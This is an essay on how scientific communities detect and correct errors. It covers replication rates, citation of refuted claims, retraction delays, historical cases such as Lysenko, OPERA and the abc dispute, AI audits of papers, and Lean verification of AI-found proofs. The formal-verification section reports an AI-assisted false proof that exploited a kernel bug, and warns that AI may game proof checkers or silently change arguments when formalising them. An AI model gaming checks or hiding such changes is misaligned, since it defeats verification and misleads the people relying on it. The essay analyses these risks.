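Accounts of the 2015 project disagree about its result. *Can a Good Theory Be Built Using Bad Ingredients?* gives the success rate as a third, while Times of San Diego reports that 39 of the 100 experiments replicated. The lower figure counts significant effects, and the higher one counts the replications that the teams themselves judged successful. Other definitions change the answer much more:

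| Definition of success | Psychology, 2015 | SCORE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The replication finds a significant effect in the original direction | 36% | 49% |
| Researchers judge that the result replicated | 39% | 51% |
| The original effect falls within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% | 29% |
| The effect is significant when the old and new data are combined | 68% | 75% |

A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.15. The replication's interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.23. It excludes zero, so the effect is significant and the replication succeeds by the first definition. It also excludes 0.25, so the replication fails by the third. If the replication had found the same 0.15 with only 100 people, its interval would run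 from −0.05 to 0.34. That range includes both zero and 0.25, so both verdicts would reverse. By the last definition the replication succeeds either way, because the original data are pooled with the new data.

SCORE did better than the 2015 project on three definitions of successful replication and worse on the other, probably in part because its replications were mostly much larger. This made their confidence intervals narrower and so less likely to contain the original effect. If journals prefer positive results, the definition that combines old and new data overstates how often findings replicate, because it includes the original studies, whose effects this preference inflates.

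The first definition suits someone who wants to know whether an effect exists, while a doctor choosing a dose may care more about the third. Meeting either definition doesn't prove that the original claim was true. Tyner and colleagues point out that a study and its replication may share a faulty measure and so make the same mistake. A failed replication is also ambiguous, because it can miss a real effect that is smaller than the one reported. SCORE's replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported. But if the true correlation in the example were half the reported one, a study of 545 people would miss it about 17% of the time.

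People can often predict which findings will fail to replicate, so some doubt already exists in the community before anyone runs a replication. In the SCORE program, two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures, while three automated systems built for the program were not consistently accurate.

### After a claim fails

Publishing a contradictory result adds a criticism to the literature, but studies of citations suggest that many scientists do not take it into account.

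In 2021 Tom Hardwicke and colleagues examined four psychology findings that large multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. Favorable citations of the original studies fell only slightly afterwards, and most papers that cited an original did not mention the replication. Among those that cited both and still favored the original, about half offered some defense of it. Defending the original is legitimate, since the community does not have to accept every replication, but citing it favorably without addressing the replication is harder to excuse.

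Athina Tatsioni, Nikolaos Bonitsis and John Ioannidis reported in 2007 that some medical claims were still cited favorably years after trials had contradicted them. Two studies in 1993 had reported less heart disease among people who took vitamin E. A large randomized trial found no benefit in 2000, yet half of the articles that cited the 1993 studies in 2005 were still favorable to the claim. The researchers also sampled articles from 2006 that cited work on beta-carotene, and 62.5% were favorable to the idea that it protects against cancer, a decade after trials had contradicted it. Articles that mentioned the contrary trials were less favorable, so part of the problem may be that other authors did not know about those trials or chose to leave them out.

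Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers that later replicated with papers that did not. Times Higher Education reports that in their sample of 80, those that failed to replicate received an average of 16 more citations a year. Only 12% of later citations to these papers acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, which then attract more attention.

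In a comment in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post named after the study, Carol Ting objects that this analysis seems to treat every non-significant replication from the 2015 project as proof of a false positive. She is right that a non-significant replication doesn't prove that the original result was a false positive. But randomly misclassifying some papers would normally hide a difference in citations, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

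Citations are also an imperfect measure of belief. Some authors copy references without thinking about them. And scientists who stop believing in vitamin E may stop writing about it, so that those who still cite the old studies are disproportionately those who still believe them. A community's beliefs could therefore change faster than its citations do.

### Retractions

In a 2021 study of retracted biomedical papers, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider found that only about 5% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction acknowledged that it had been withdrawn, even though a retraction is supposed to reduce doubt about a paper's reliability.

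Retraction is also slow, typically coming about 2.4 years after publication (文, 2026, *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*). Nobody knows how much of that time passes before a journal learns of the problem, because journals usually do not disclose when they received the first complaint.

A committee of the US National Academies, with Schneider among its members, addressed these delays in the National Academies' *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, which came out on November 24, 2026. It wants editors to finish most reviews of a challenge to a single paper within 12 weeks, and nearly all within six months. Existing guidelines ask only for a prompt response. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, a summary of the report, lists further recommendations:

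- Editors should decide whether a paper is reliable without waiting for a university to decide whether anyone is guilty of misconduct.
- Journals should publish interim notices to warn readers while a review is under way.
- They should monitor public and digital media for concerns.
- They should confirm that they have received a concern and tell the critic how the case ended.
- They should link every notice to the affected article and make the information free for both people and computers to read.

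The committee's chair, the cell biologist Randy Schekman, also hopes to make it psychologically easier for authors to correct honest mistakes. It could help to separate the question of whether a result is reliable from the question of whether anyone is guilty. An editor who finds a coding error can then withdraw the result without accusing anyone, so both the author and the critic have less to fear. But the recommendations rest on the committee's judgment, and nobody has tested whether deadlines lead to better decisions or only faster ones. The research ethicist C. K. Gunsalus calls the advice on timetables sensible and useful, but warns that some of the report's other appeals repeat familiar ideals that are hard to enforce.

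According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the report itself was delayed from November 19 to November 24 because some of its references gave authors the wrong first names. Staff had added references while revising the report after peer review, and nobody had run the required final check. Within those five days, the Academies checked every citation, fixed the errors and explained what had gone wrong. The errors were easy to correct because no conclusion depended on the names and nobody had a reason to defend them.

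### Does reputation keep scientists honest?

David Hull's argument about reputation depends on scientists using one another's work. Scientists get the credit they want when others build on their results, and anyone who builds on a fabricated result suffers for it and will want the culprit punished. A low replication rate does not directly refute this argument, which is about cheating, because most failed replications probably involve chance, weak methods or selective reporting by sincere people.

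The replication rate affects how likely fraud is to be caught. Suppose a scientist would lose ten times as much from exposure as she would gain from a fabricated result. She then benefits on average from cheating if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Where 1% of papers are replications, at most about one paper in 100 is replicated. Other researchers may detect the fraud in other ways, but they can rarely inspect the data. If a failed replication barely changes a paper's citations, even a researcher whose result has failed may lose little.

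Corrections can also come too late to affect the person responsible. Alvin Goldman and Philip Kitcher used decision theory to ask when scientists who pursue credit will also serve the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such models need to include the likelihood of detection within a relevant period. A researcher on a two-year contract who fabricates a result may have a permanent job before a typical retraction would appear. The psychologist Cyril Burt died in 1971, before critics exposed the suspicious numbers in his studies of inherited intelligence. Claims that matter to many people are corrected faster. When two chemists announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, other laboratories tried it at once and were reporting failures within weeks.

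Hull was right that exposure hurts scientists. In 2017 Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger reported that after a retraction, citations of the author's earlier, unretracted work fell by about 10% compared with the work of similar scientists. Eminent scientists lost more than others, but only when the retraction involved misconduct. Concern for reputation probably deters fraud in crowded fields where people quickly use each other's results, but much less where few people check them. It can also discourage an honest scientist from admitting an error if she expects others to take it for fraud.

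### When a leading scientist dies

A strong reputation can also protect a theory from criticism. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In 2019 Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who had died while still active, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists had lived.

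After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published far less in the star's subfield. The number of papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 8.6% on average, and the additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of their authors were new to the subfield.

The exact timing of a death has little to do with the state of a field, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than most studies of the published record provide. But it does not show that the dead scientists had been wrong, or that they had bullied anyone. Few of them could have blocked papers or grants directly when they died. A community can lose potential critics even when nobody threatens them. Outsiders may have stayed away out of respect, or because they doubted that they could compete. Newcomers were also less likely to enter subfields where the star's collaborators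 remained closely connected or controlled resources.

### Machine audits

AI agents now make it much easier to check old papers. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes a system that retrieves a paper's files, recreates the software it needs, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. Xu and Yang applied it to a sample of 384 political science studies.

*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a Chinese technology article, describes an audit that a US company carried out in July 2026. The company's AI agents examined all 168 papers selected for talks at that year's ICML, a machine learning conference. Of these, 92 made at least five claims that the agents could check. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of those papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

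The article says the other 58 papers could not be reproduced, but this includes papers in which the agents confirmed up to 40% of the claims. Some failures came from missing files or outdated software, and four papers relied on AI models that are no longer available. Others look like real errors. One paper promoted its method mainly for training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, but the version its authors released trained 6.31%. The audit would be easier to interpret if the company had also tested its agents on papers that people had already reproduced, to show how often the agents were at fault.

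Another group had GPT-5 look for objective errors, such as wrong equations, in published AI papers. It flagged at least one possible error in 99.2% of the papers, and 4.7 per paper on average. Human experts checked a sample and confirmed 83.2% of the flags, and the system missed about 40% of real errors. If those rates hold throughout, the average paper contains 3.9 errors that the system catches and 2.6 that it misses. Most are minor, but about 31% of the papers from the NeurIPS conference and 24% of those from ICLR had an error that could affect how readers interpret the results.

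An audit of published research can itself be hard to check, as a dispute in economics shows. In October 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen publicized an anonymous analysis of work by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who study inequality and taxation. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, explains that the auditor had two AI agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, try to replicate the economists' analyses, and had a third check the results. The audit concluded that the research had several problems. The auditor summarized the results but did not share the code or data behind them.

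Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job and compared Cowen to people who manufactured doubt about smoking. Zucman also replied that his and Saez's code and data are public, and that other researchers have scrutinized their work for years. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. welcomes cheap replication in general, but thinks the auditor's failure to make the analysis replicable is reason enough to ignore the audit.

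Zucman's reply does not prove that the audit is wrong, because years of scrutiny can miss an error. But the audit cannot establish an error if others are unable to trace it. Because the audit is anonymous, the critic may be safer from retaliation but has no reputation to lose by making a false accusation, so Hull's incentive for honesty does not apply. If the code were shared, readers could judge the criticism without knowing who made it.

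Kelkar, a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, expects cheap audits to help if researchers use them cooperatively, but fears an endless exchange of papers and replications if they use them to attack each other's work. Both are likely to happen. Agents can raise objections much faster than people can answer them, so it becomes more urgent to decide which objections deserve an answer. Requiring critics to share their code would be a reasonable start, because other people or agents could then test an objection before the authors have to respond.

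### Which norm caused the correction?

It is unclear how much of the improvement in the published record is due to shared data. In SCORE, researchers could at least approximately reproduce 91% of papers whose authors had shared both data and code, but only 38% of those whose data they had to rebuild from public sources. However, careful authors may be more willing to share, and a rerun is easier with the original files, whether or not the paper is right. Brodeur and colleagues found that much of the rise in sharing at journals that appointed a data editor came within a year of the appointment, which suggests that enforcement makes authors share their files. Further evidence is needed to show whether readers then find more errors and whether the community acts on them.

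The other cases have the same difficulty. When support for vitamin E declined, the critics had a large trial that met the accepted standard of evidence, had prominent journals to publish it in, and did not need approval from the scientists who had made the original claim. The record cannot show which of these advantages was necessary. Even the deaths that Azoulay and colleagues studied simultaneously removed a critic, an employer, a source of grants and a person whom others were reluctant to contradict.

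Publishers could learn more by introducing one rule at a time. Suppose 40 journals agreed to hire data editors and drew lots to decide which 20 would do so two years before the rest. If independent teams then checked the same number of papers from each group and reported every error they found, the publishers could see whether having data editors reduced errors before publication and whether it sped up corrections afterwards.

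## Historical cases of suppressed, delayed and successful criticism

Historians work from letters, minutes and archives, and cannot test journan rules by assigning them at random. Their sources sometimes show that a famous story about stubborn scientists is partly wrong.

### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from Ukraine, became famous in the late 1920s for vernalization, a treatment in which farmers moisten and chill winter wheat seeds so that they can sow them in spring. The effect is real, and others had described it before him. But Lysenko went on to claim that vernalization would greatly increase harvests, that such treatments could permanently change a plant's heredity, and that genes did not exist.

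Plant scientists at first took Trofim Lysenko's work seriously, and Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading plant geneticist, helped to promote it, as the historian Nils Roll-Hansen shows in *The Lysenko Effect* (2005). At this stage ordinary criticism might have corrected Lysenko's mistakes. In 1936 Petr Konstantinov and two colleagues reported that trials at many experimental stations had found almost no benefit from vernalized seed. Lysenko's own figures came largely from questionnaires that collective farms filled in, and farm managers had good reason to report success. Lysenko replied that his critics' data were erroneous and that people who insisted on them would be swept away along with them.

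The threat was credible because Stalin had publicly applauded Lysenko the year before. David Joravsky argued in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) that officials backed Lysenko mainly because he promised quick results after forced collectivization had devastated farming, and that Marxist theory mattered much less. The police arrested two successive heads of the agricultural academy, and Lysenko took over the post in 1938. In August 1940 the police arrested Vavilov, who by then openly opposed Lysenko. A court sentenced Vavilov to death, and the authorities later commuted the sentence to 20 years. He died of starvation in a Saratov prison in January 1943.

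Geneticists regained some influence after the war, until the academy met in Moscow from July 31 to August 7, 1948. Lysenko gave the main speech, which condemned genetics as a foreign and reactionary doctrine. Kirill Rossianov, a historian who studied the draft, found that Stalin had edited it himself. Lysenko had written that all science depends on social class, and Stalin mockingly asked in the margin whether that included mathematics. A few speakers defended genetics. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his speech, and three of the defenders immediately recanted. Another, Iosif Rapoport, refused, and lost his job and his party membership. Over the following months, officials closed laboratories, withdrew textbooks and dismissed geneticists, some of whom went to labor camps. Many accounts say that about 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or worse,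 but this figure is hard to verify.

Soviet biologists now agreed with Lysenko in public, but their agreement was not evidence that he was right. Suppose that, under such threats, 97% of biologists would endorse an official doctrine whether it was true or false. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the doctrine is true by 0.97/0.97, or 1, so even a thousand endorsements don't change the odds. Miller calls such agreement "non-cognitive". An outsider could also have noticed that very few geneticists beyond Soviet influence believed Lysenko. They had seen the same kinds of evidence and had nothing to fear from him.

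Lysenko's critics had checked his claims about wheat, found the error and published it by 1936, but for nearly 30 years they could not safely pursue the matter. They needed protection more than data, and Lysenko kept much of his power for 12 years after James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. Some critics gained protection after Stalin died that same year. About 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko in 1955, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who had led the atomic bomb project, gave geneticists a place to work in his own institute. But Nikita Khrushchev, like Stalin, admired Lysenko. The Academy of Sciences did not remove Lysenko as director of its genetics institute or send a commission to his experimental farm until after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. The commission found serious faults in Lysenko's claims about breeding dairy cattle.

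### The bacterial cause of stomach ulcers

Doctors took a long time to find the cause of stomach ulcers, even though no government stopped them from studying it. In the usual story, most doctors believed that acid and stress caused ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, and researchers gave up on the idea that an infection was responsible. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in Perth, Australia, in the early 1980s. Doctors ridiculed them until Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and fell ill. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman used the case to illustrate how one misleading result can end a line of research if everybody hears of it.

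In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (2021), Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann tested the claim about Palmer. They searched the medical literature on the causes of ulcers from the decade before his paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis, so his study cannot have been the main reason they did. The ulcer case is therefore not a good example of Zollman's model, though this does not refute the model.

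The usual account of the 1980s also overstates the early evidence that bacteria cause ulcers. Marshall and Warren reported in *The Lancet* in 1984 that they had found the bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including almost all those with ulcers. This did not show that the bacteria caused the ulcers, since they might thrive in tissue that was already damaged. Most people who carry the bacteria never develop an ulcer, and drugs that reduce acid do heal ulcers, at least for a while. Marshall's experiment on himself did not settle the question either, because he was only one person and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but not an ulcer.

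Better evidence came from treating patients. In a 1988 trial by Marshall and colleagues, duodenal ulcers, which form just below the stomach, came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who had lost them. This comparison was not fully random, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. In 1993 an Austrian team randomly assigned patients to antibiotics or a placebo and gave both groups an acid-reducing drug. Ulcers returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group. A panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in February 1994.

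The physician Kimball Atwood concluded in 2004 that the medical profession had accepted the discovery about as fast as the evidence justified. He is mostly right about the decade after 1984. A leading journal published the claim, researchers in several countries tested it, and both sides accepted randomized trials as the standard. The trials could perhaps have come sooner, but companies that sold acid-reducing drugs, which patients took for years, had little reason to pay for tests of a quick cure.

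John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958. A leading American medical journal rejected his paper, and a disciplinary committee in Athens fined him 4,000 drachmas. His colleagues legitimately objected that he had never compared his patients with an untreated group. But a small trial would have been a better response than a fine, because it could have shown whether he was right.

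### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, which would contradict Einstein's special theory of relativity, and publicly asked other people to find their mistake. They had timed neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, over the 730 kilometers from CERN, near Geneva, to an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy. The neutrinos appeared to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, a difference in speed of about 25 parts in a million. The team put the uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, so chance alone was a very unlikely explanation.

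The team had spent months looking for an error. They offered no theory to explain the result and invited other physicists to examine and repeat the measurement. Some members thought the announcement was premature and kept their names off the paper.

Outsiders quickly found reasons to doubt the result. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos moving at this speed would have lost much of their energy on the way. Others pointed to neutrinos from a star that astronomers saw explode in 1987. If those neutrinos had moved at the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the star's light, but they arrived only hours before it. This comparison was not decisive because the star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's. These arguments made an error seem more likely but could not show where it was.

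One suspected source of error was the beam. CERN had sent protons in pulses that lasted about 10,000 nanoseconds, so the team could not tell when any particular neutrino had set out and had to compare the overall shapes of the pulses. In the autumn CERN sent pulses about three nanoseconds long, and OPERA timed 20 neutrinos individually. They seemed to be early by almost the same amount. The new test ruled out a mistake about the pulses, but the team had used the same clock and cables, so it could not rule out a fault in those.

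In February 2012 the team announced that it had found two faults. A fiber-optic cable carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver was not fully screwed in, which made the neutrinos look about 74 nanoseconds early. A clock also ran slightly fast, which made them look about 15 nanoseconds late. The net error was about 59 nanoseconds, close to the whole effect. Physicists confirmed the timing problem using cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both OPERA and another detector in the same laboratory. They found that OPERA's clock had shifted in 2008 and returned to normal when the team fixed the cable. Meanwhile, ICARUS, a rival experiment at Gran Sasso, had timed neutrinos from the same beam with its own equipment.

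| Measurement | How much earlier than light | Approximate uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA, September 2011 | 60.7 ns | 10 ns |
| OPERA with short pulses, November 2011 | 62.1 ns | Not much smaller, since the equipment was the same |
| ICARUS, March 2012 | 0.3 ns | 10 ns |
| OPERA after corrections, July 2012 | 6.5 ns | 11 ns |

The last two results match the speed of light within the uncertainty. ICARUS timed only seven neutrinos, but they were better evidence than many more from OPERA would have been, because their timing did not depend on OPERA's loose cable.

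The community followed the norms of open criticism, public standards and independence in this case, and corrected the error within six months. Even so, two of OPERA's leaders, who had invited the criticism, resigned in March 2012 after a vote showed that the team was divided over their leadership. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because physicists around the world cared about the answer, nobody's income depended on neutrinos being faster than light, and a second detector happened to be in the same laboratory.

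### The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

Mathematicians, who cannot settle a dispute by measurement, have disagreed since 2012 about whether Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University has proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns equations a + b = c in which the three whole numbers share no prime factor. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) gives the example 5 + 27 = 32. The primes that divide these numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is less than 32. Of the 3,044 equations of this kind in which a and b are at most 100, only seven have a product smaller than c. The conjecture is that if you raise the product to any fixed power greater than 1, c exceeds the result in only finitely many equations.

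Mochizuki's four papers run to more than 500 pages and depend on about 500 more pages of his earlier work. Mathematicians who tried to read them tended to get stuck in the same place. After a meeting in Oxford in 2015, three people wrote separately and unprompted to the number theorist Brian Conrad to say that they had followed the argument until the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. One of the proof's supporters said that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied it in depth and accepted it, but Conrad observed that only people close to Mochizuki had vouched for it. The doubters' agreement carries more weight than their number suggests because they reached it independently.

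One of Conrad's correspondents was Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who won the Fields Medal in 2018. He and Jakob Stix, an expert in Mochizuki's own area, spent a week with Mochizuki in Kyoto that March. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they concluded that "there is no proof". Their objection comes down to a missing factor. In simplified form, let h be the quantity that the proof has to limit, and d the quantity that is supposed to limit it. The argument uses a prime number, and if that prime is 11, Mochizuki's inequality is roughly

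−h ≤ 3d − 11h.

It follows that 10h ≤ 3d, so h can be large only if d is. The 11 in front of h is the average of the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Scholze and Stix argue that these squares disappear once all the quantities are on a consistent scale, which leaves

−h ≤ 3d − h.

Now h cancels and only 0 ≤ 3d remains, which puts no limit on h at all.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated objects as identical when his theory requires keeping them distinct. They answered that he had failed, in a week of discussions, to explain why this mattered. In 2021 he published the papers in a journal run by his own institute. He was its chief editor, but other editors handled the papers. The number theorist Frank Calegari had complained in 2017 that abc was "a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else", and publication did not change this. In his blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture*,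 Peter Woit told readers not to believe the journal. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), the mathematician Kirti Joshi argues that Scholze and Stix are wrong to say the argument cannot work, but that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete.

In the dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, nobody was silenced and both sides put their arguments online. But the community lacks a public standard precise enough to settle whether one step follows from another. When experts disagree about a step, someone has to carry the burden of proof. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, placed it on the person claiming the proof, because an argument that convinces only its author is not yet a proof. This is a sensible rule for deciding what others may rely on, but it cannot show that Mochizuki is wrong, and it might exclude a correct argument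 that few people have the patience to learn.

Both Mochizuki and independent mathematicians now hope that a computer can help. Researchers in Japan, the Netherlands and Canada have formed Project LANA to write the theory in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. Its members were still suspending judgment in July 2026, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many of them could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, but did not know whether the fault lay in the proof or in their own understanding.

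In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), Mochizuki describes his own group's Lean code for that step as "skeletal". He values Lean mainly as a way to communicate an argument he considers simple. He plans to package parts of the theory as black boxes and fill in the details later. This could show exactly what he is claiming, but until his group fills in those details, a computer can confirm only that his conclusion follows if the black boxes contain what he says they do.

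The abc conjecture may soon be proved another way. On December 7, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it and several other famous conjectures with the company's AI, Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he first released only the formal statements, with a placeholder where each proof belongs. Such a proof would establish that the conjecture is true, but not that Mochizuki's argument was sound, because a flawed argument can reach a true conclusion.

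### How a computer checked the Riemann proof

Less than three weeks earlier, on November 20, Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found together. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and had no accompanying paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, as Alpöge explained, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians could not have read a proof that long in years, but they certified it as correct the next day.

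They could do this because the proof was machine-checked, which means it was written in a formal language so that a computer could verify every step. In Lean, a program called the kernel accepts only steps that follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. The author's reputation is irrelevant, so the method helps with what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. No mathematician can check every result she needs, so many rely on authors they know or journals they trust, as Hardwig's physicists relied on their colleagues.

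Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions that people should ask about such code, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four:

1. Is the formal statement right? Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had checked.
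2. Does the code compile, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one? Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

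People still have to answer the first question, because a computer cannot determine what they meant. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers and forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a meaningful statement, but nobody will be able to prove it.

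A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If a faulty definition describes objects that cannot exist, any claim about all such objects is true, and a short, valid proof may establish nothing of interest. The Riemann hypothesis was less exposed to this risk. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published its formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make it easier to prove. Like the plan of a registered report, it was a public standard that everyone could inspect in advance.

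Other statements are much harder to inspect. According to Buzzard, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most complicated ones. He also looked at 290 theorems for which OpenAI had released Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have been misled.

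Proof checkers can be faulty too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. It was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel. An old version of a separate checker, nanoda, also accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that nanoda's developer had fixed his a week before the kernel bug came to light.

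Lawrence Paulson, who has developed rival software, drew a more pessimistic lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. This is a fair warning against treating each checker as separate evidence. An AI that searches for weaknesses may find a false proof that passes two checkers, even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each checker misses one false proof in 1,000, a random false proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both, but the AI's proofs are not random.

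Lean's developers have since added a checker that has been proved unable to accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Faults in the software that runs it could still cause errors, so they also translated it into another programming language, as de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shortened proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed six checkers. Any remaining error would have to escape all six, so the result is now more secure than most theorems that mathematicians have checked only by reading.

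A computer check also doesn't show that the written argument is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine another proof that OpenAI had announced, about the equations for fluid flow, and argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When an AI translates a flawed argument into Lean, it may repair the flaw or take a different route without reporting the change. The theorem is then true, but a student who studies the written proof learns a flawed argument.

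Alpöge's proof avoided this problem at first because it had no written version. But mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from several AI systems, but it takes 13 key claims from the Lean code without proving them in ordinary language. On the day Alpöge released the proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

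### Asking authors to understand their results

The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, decided that a correct proof is not enough if its authors cannot explain it, even when a computer can check it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee observes that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Under its experimental rules, authors may submit at most five papers. Every submission is public and carries its authors' names, and at least one author has to explain the work in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

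Authors who understand their work can notice when a formal statement is not the one they intended, and can answer critics. The dispute over the abc conjecture shows how much answering critics matters, because they were ready to listen but could not get an explanation that satisfied them. Public submissions also let anyone competent look for errors before the committee decides. But reviewers who see a famous name may be more lenient, and a junior researcher may hesitate to submit a bold idea if a rejection would be public.

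The video is a fairly weak test of understanding. An author could read a script that an AI wrote, whereas answers to a few unexpected questions would be much harder to fake. But the conference may not have time for live questioning. Its public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, and even ten minutes of questions per paper would take about 280 hours. Since the rules apply to every submission, the organizers will find it hard to tell which rules made a difference.

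### How much a few cases can prove

Lysenko's career alone refutes the idea that wide agreement among qualified scientists is always evidence that they are right. OPERA's second measurement shows that a team can repeat a result exactly without making it more likely to be true. Historical cases can also show that a mechanism found in a model or laboratory experiment operates among real scientists whose careers are at stake.

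Historical cases cannot show how often experts wrongly reject new ideas, because people choose cases for how they ended. If experts in a field rejected 1,000 unconventional ideas, ten of which were correct, and historians wrote only about those ten, readers would conclude that experts are usually wrong to reject a new idea, although these experts were right 99% of the time. Marshall and Warren are famous because they were right, and almost nobody remembers the doctors whose theories about ulcers failed.

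Cases also differ in many ways at once. Comparing OPERA with Soviet genetics cannot isolate the effect of freedom to speak, because the OPERA team also had a rival detector nearby and a question with a numerical answer. Soviet physics is a closer comparison. Early in 1949, a few months after Lysenko's triumph, officials called off a planned conference that was expected to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as idealist philosophy. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) recounts a story in which Kurchatov warned the authorities that the atomic bomb depended on both theories. If the story is true, physicists were safer because the state would soon find out whether they were correct. But they also had a powerful advocate inside the bomb project, and no physicist had won Stalin's favor by promising to build a bomb without relativity.

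## Debate before a judge: the theory

A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if every step followed fixed rules, but few claims outside mathematics can be written in that form. A minister who must decide whether a reactor design is safe may face thousands of pages of engineering that she has no time to read and could not follow. If she asks one expert, she has to take his word. In a debate, she hears two experts try to expose each other's errors, and she rules only on the points where they disagree. Supporters of debate hope that ruling on those points takes much less knowledge than answering the original question.

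### Kantrowitz's science court

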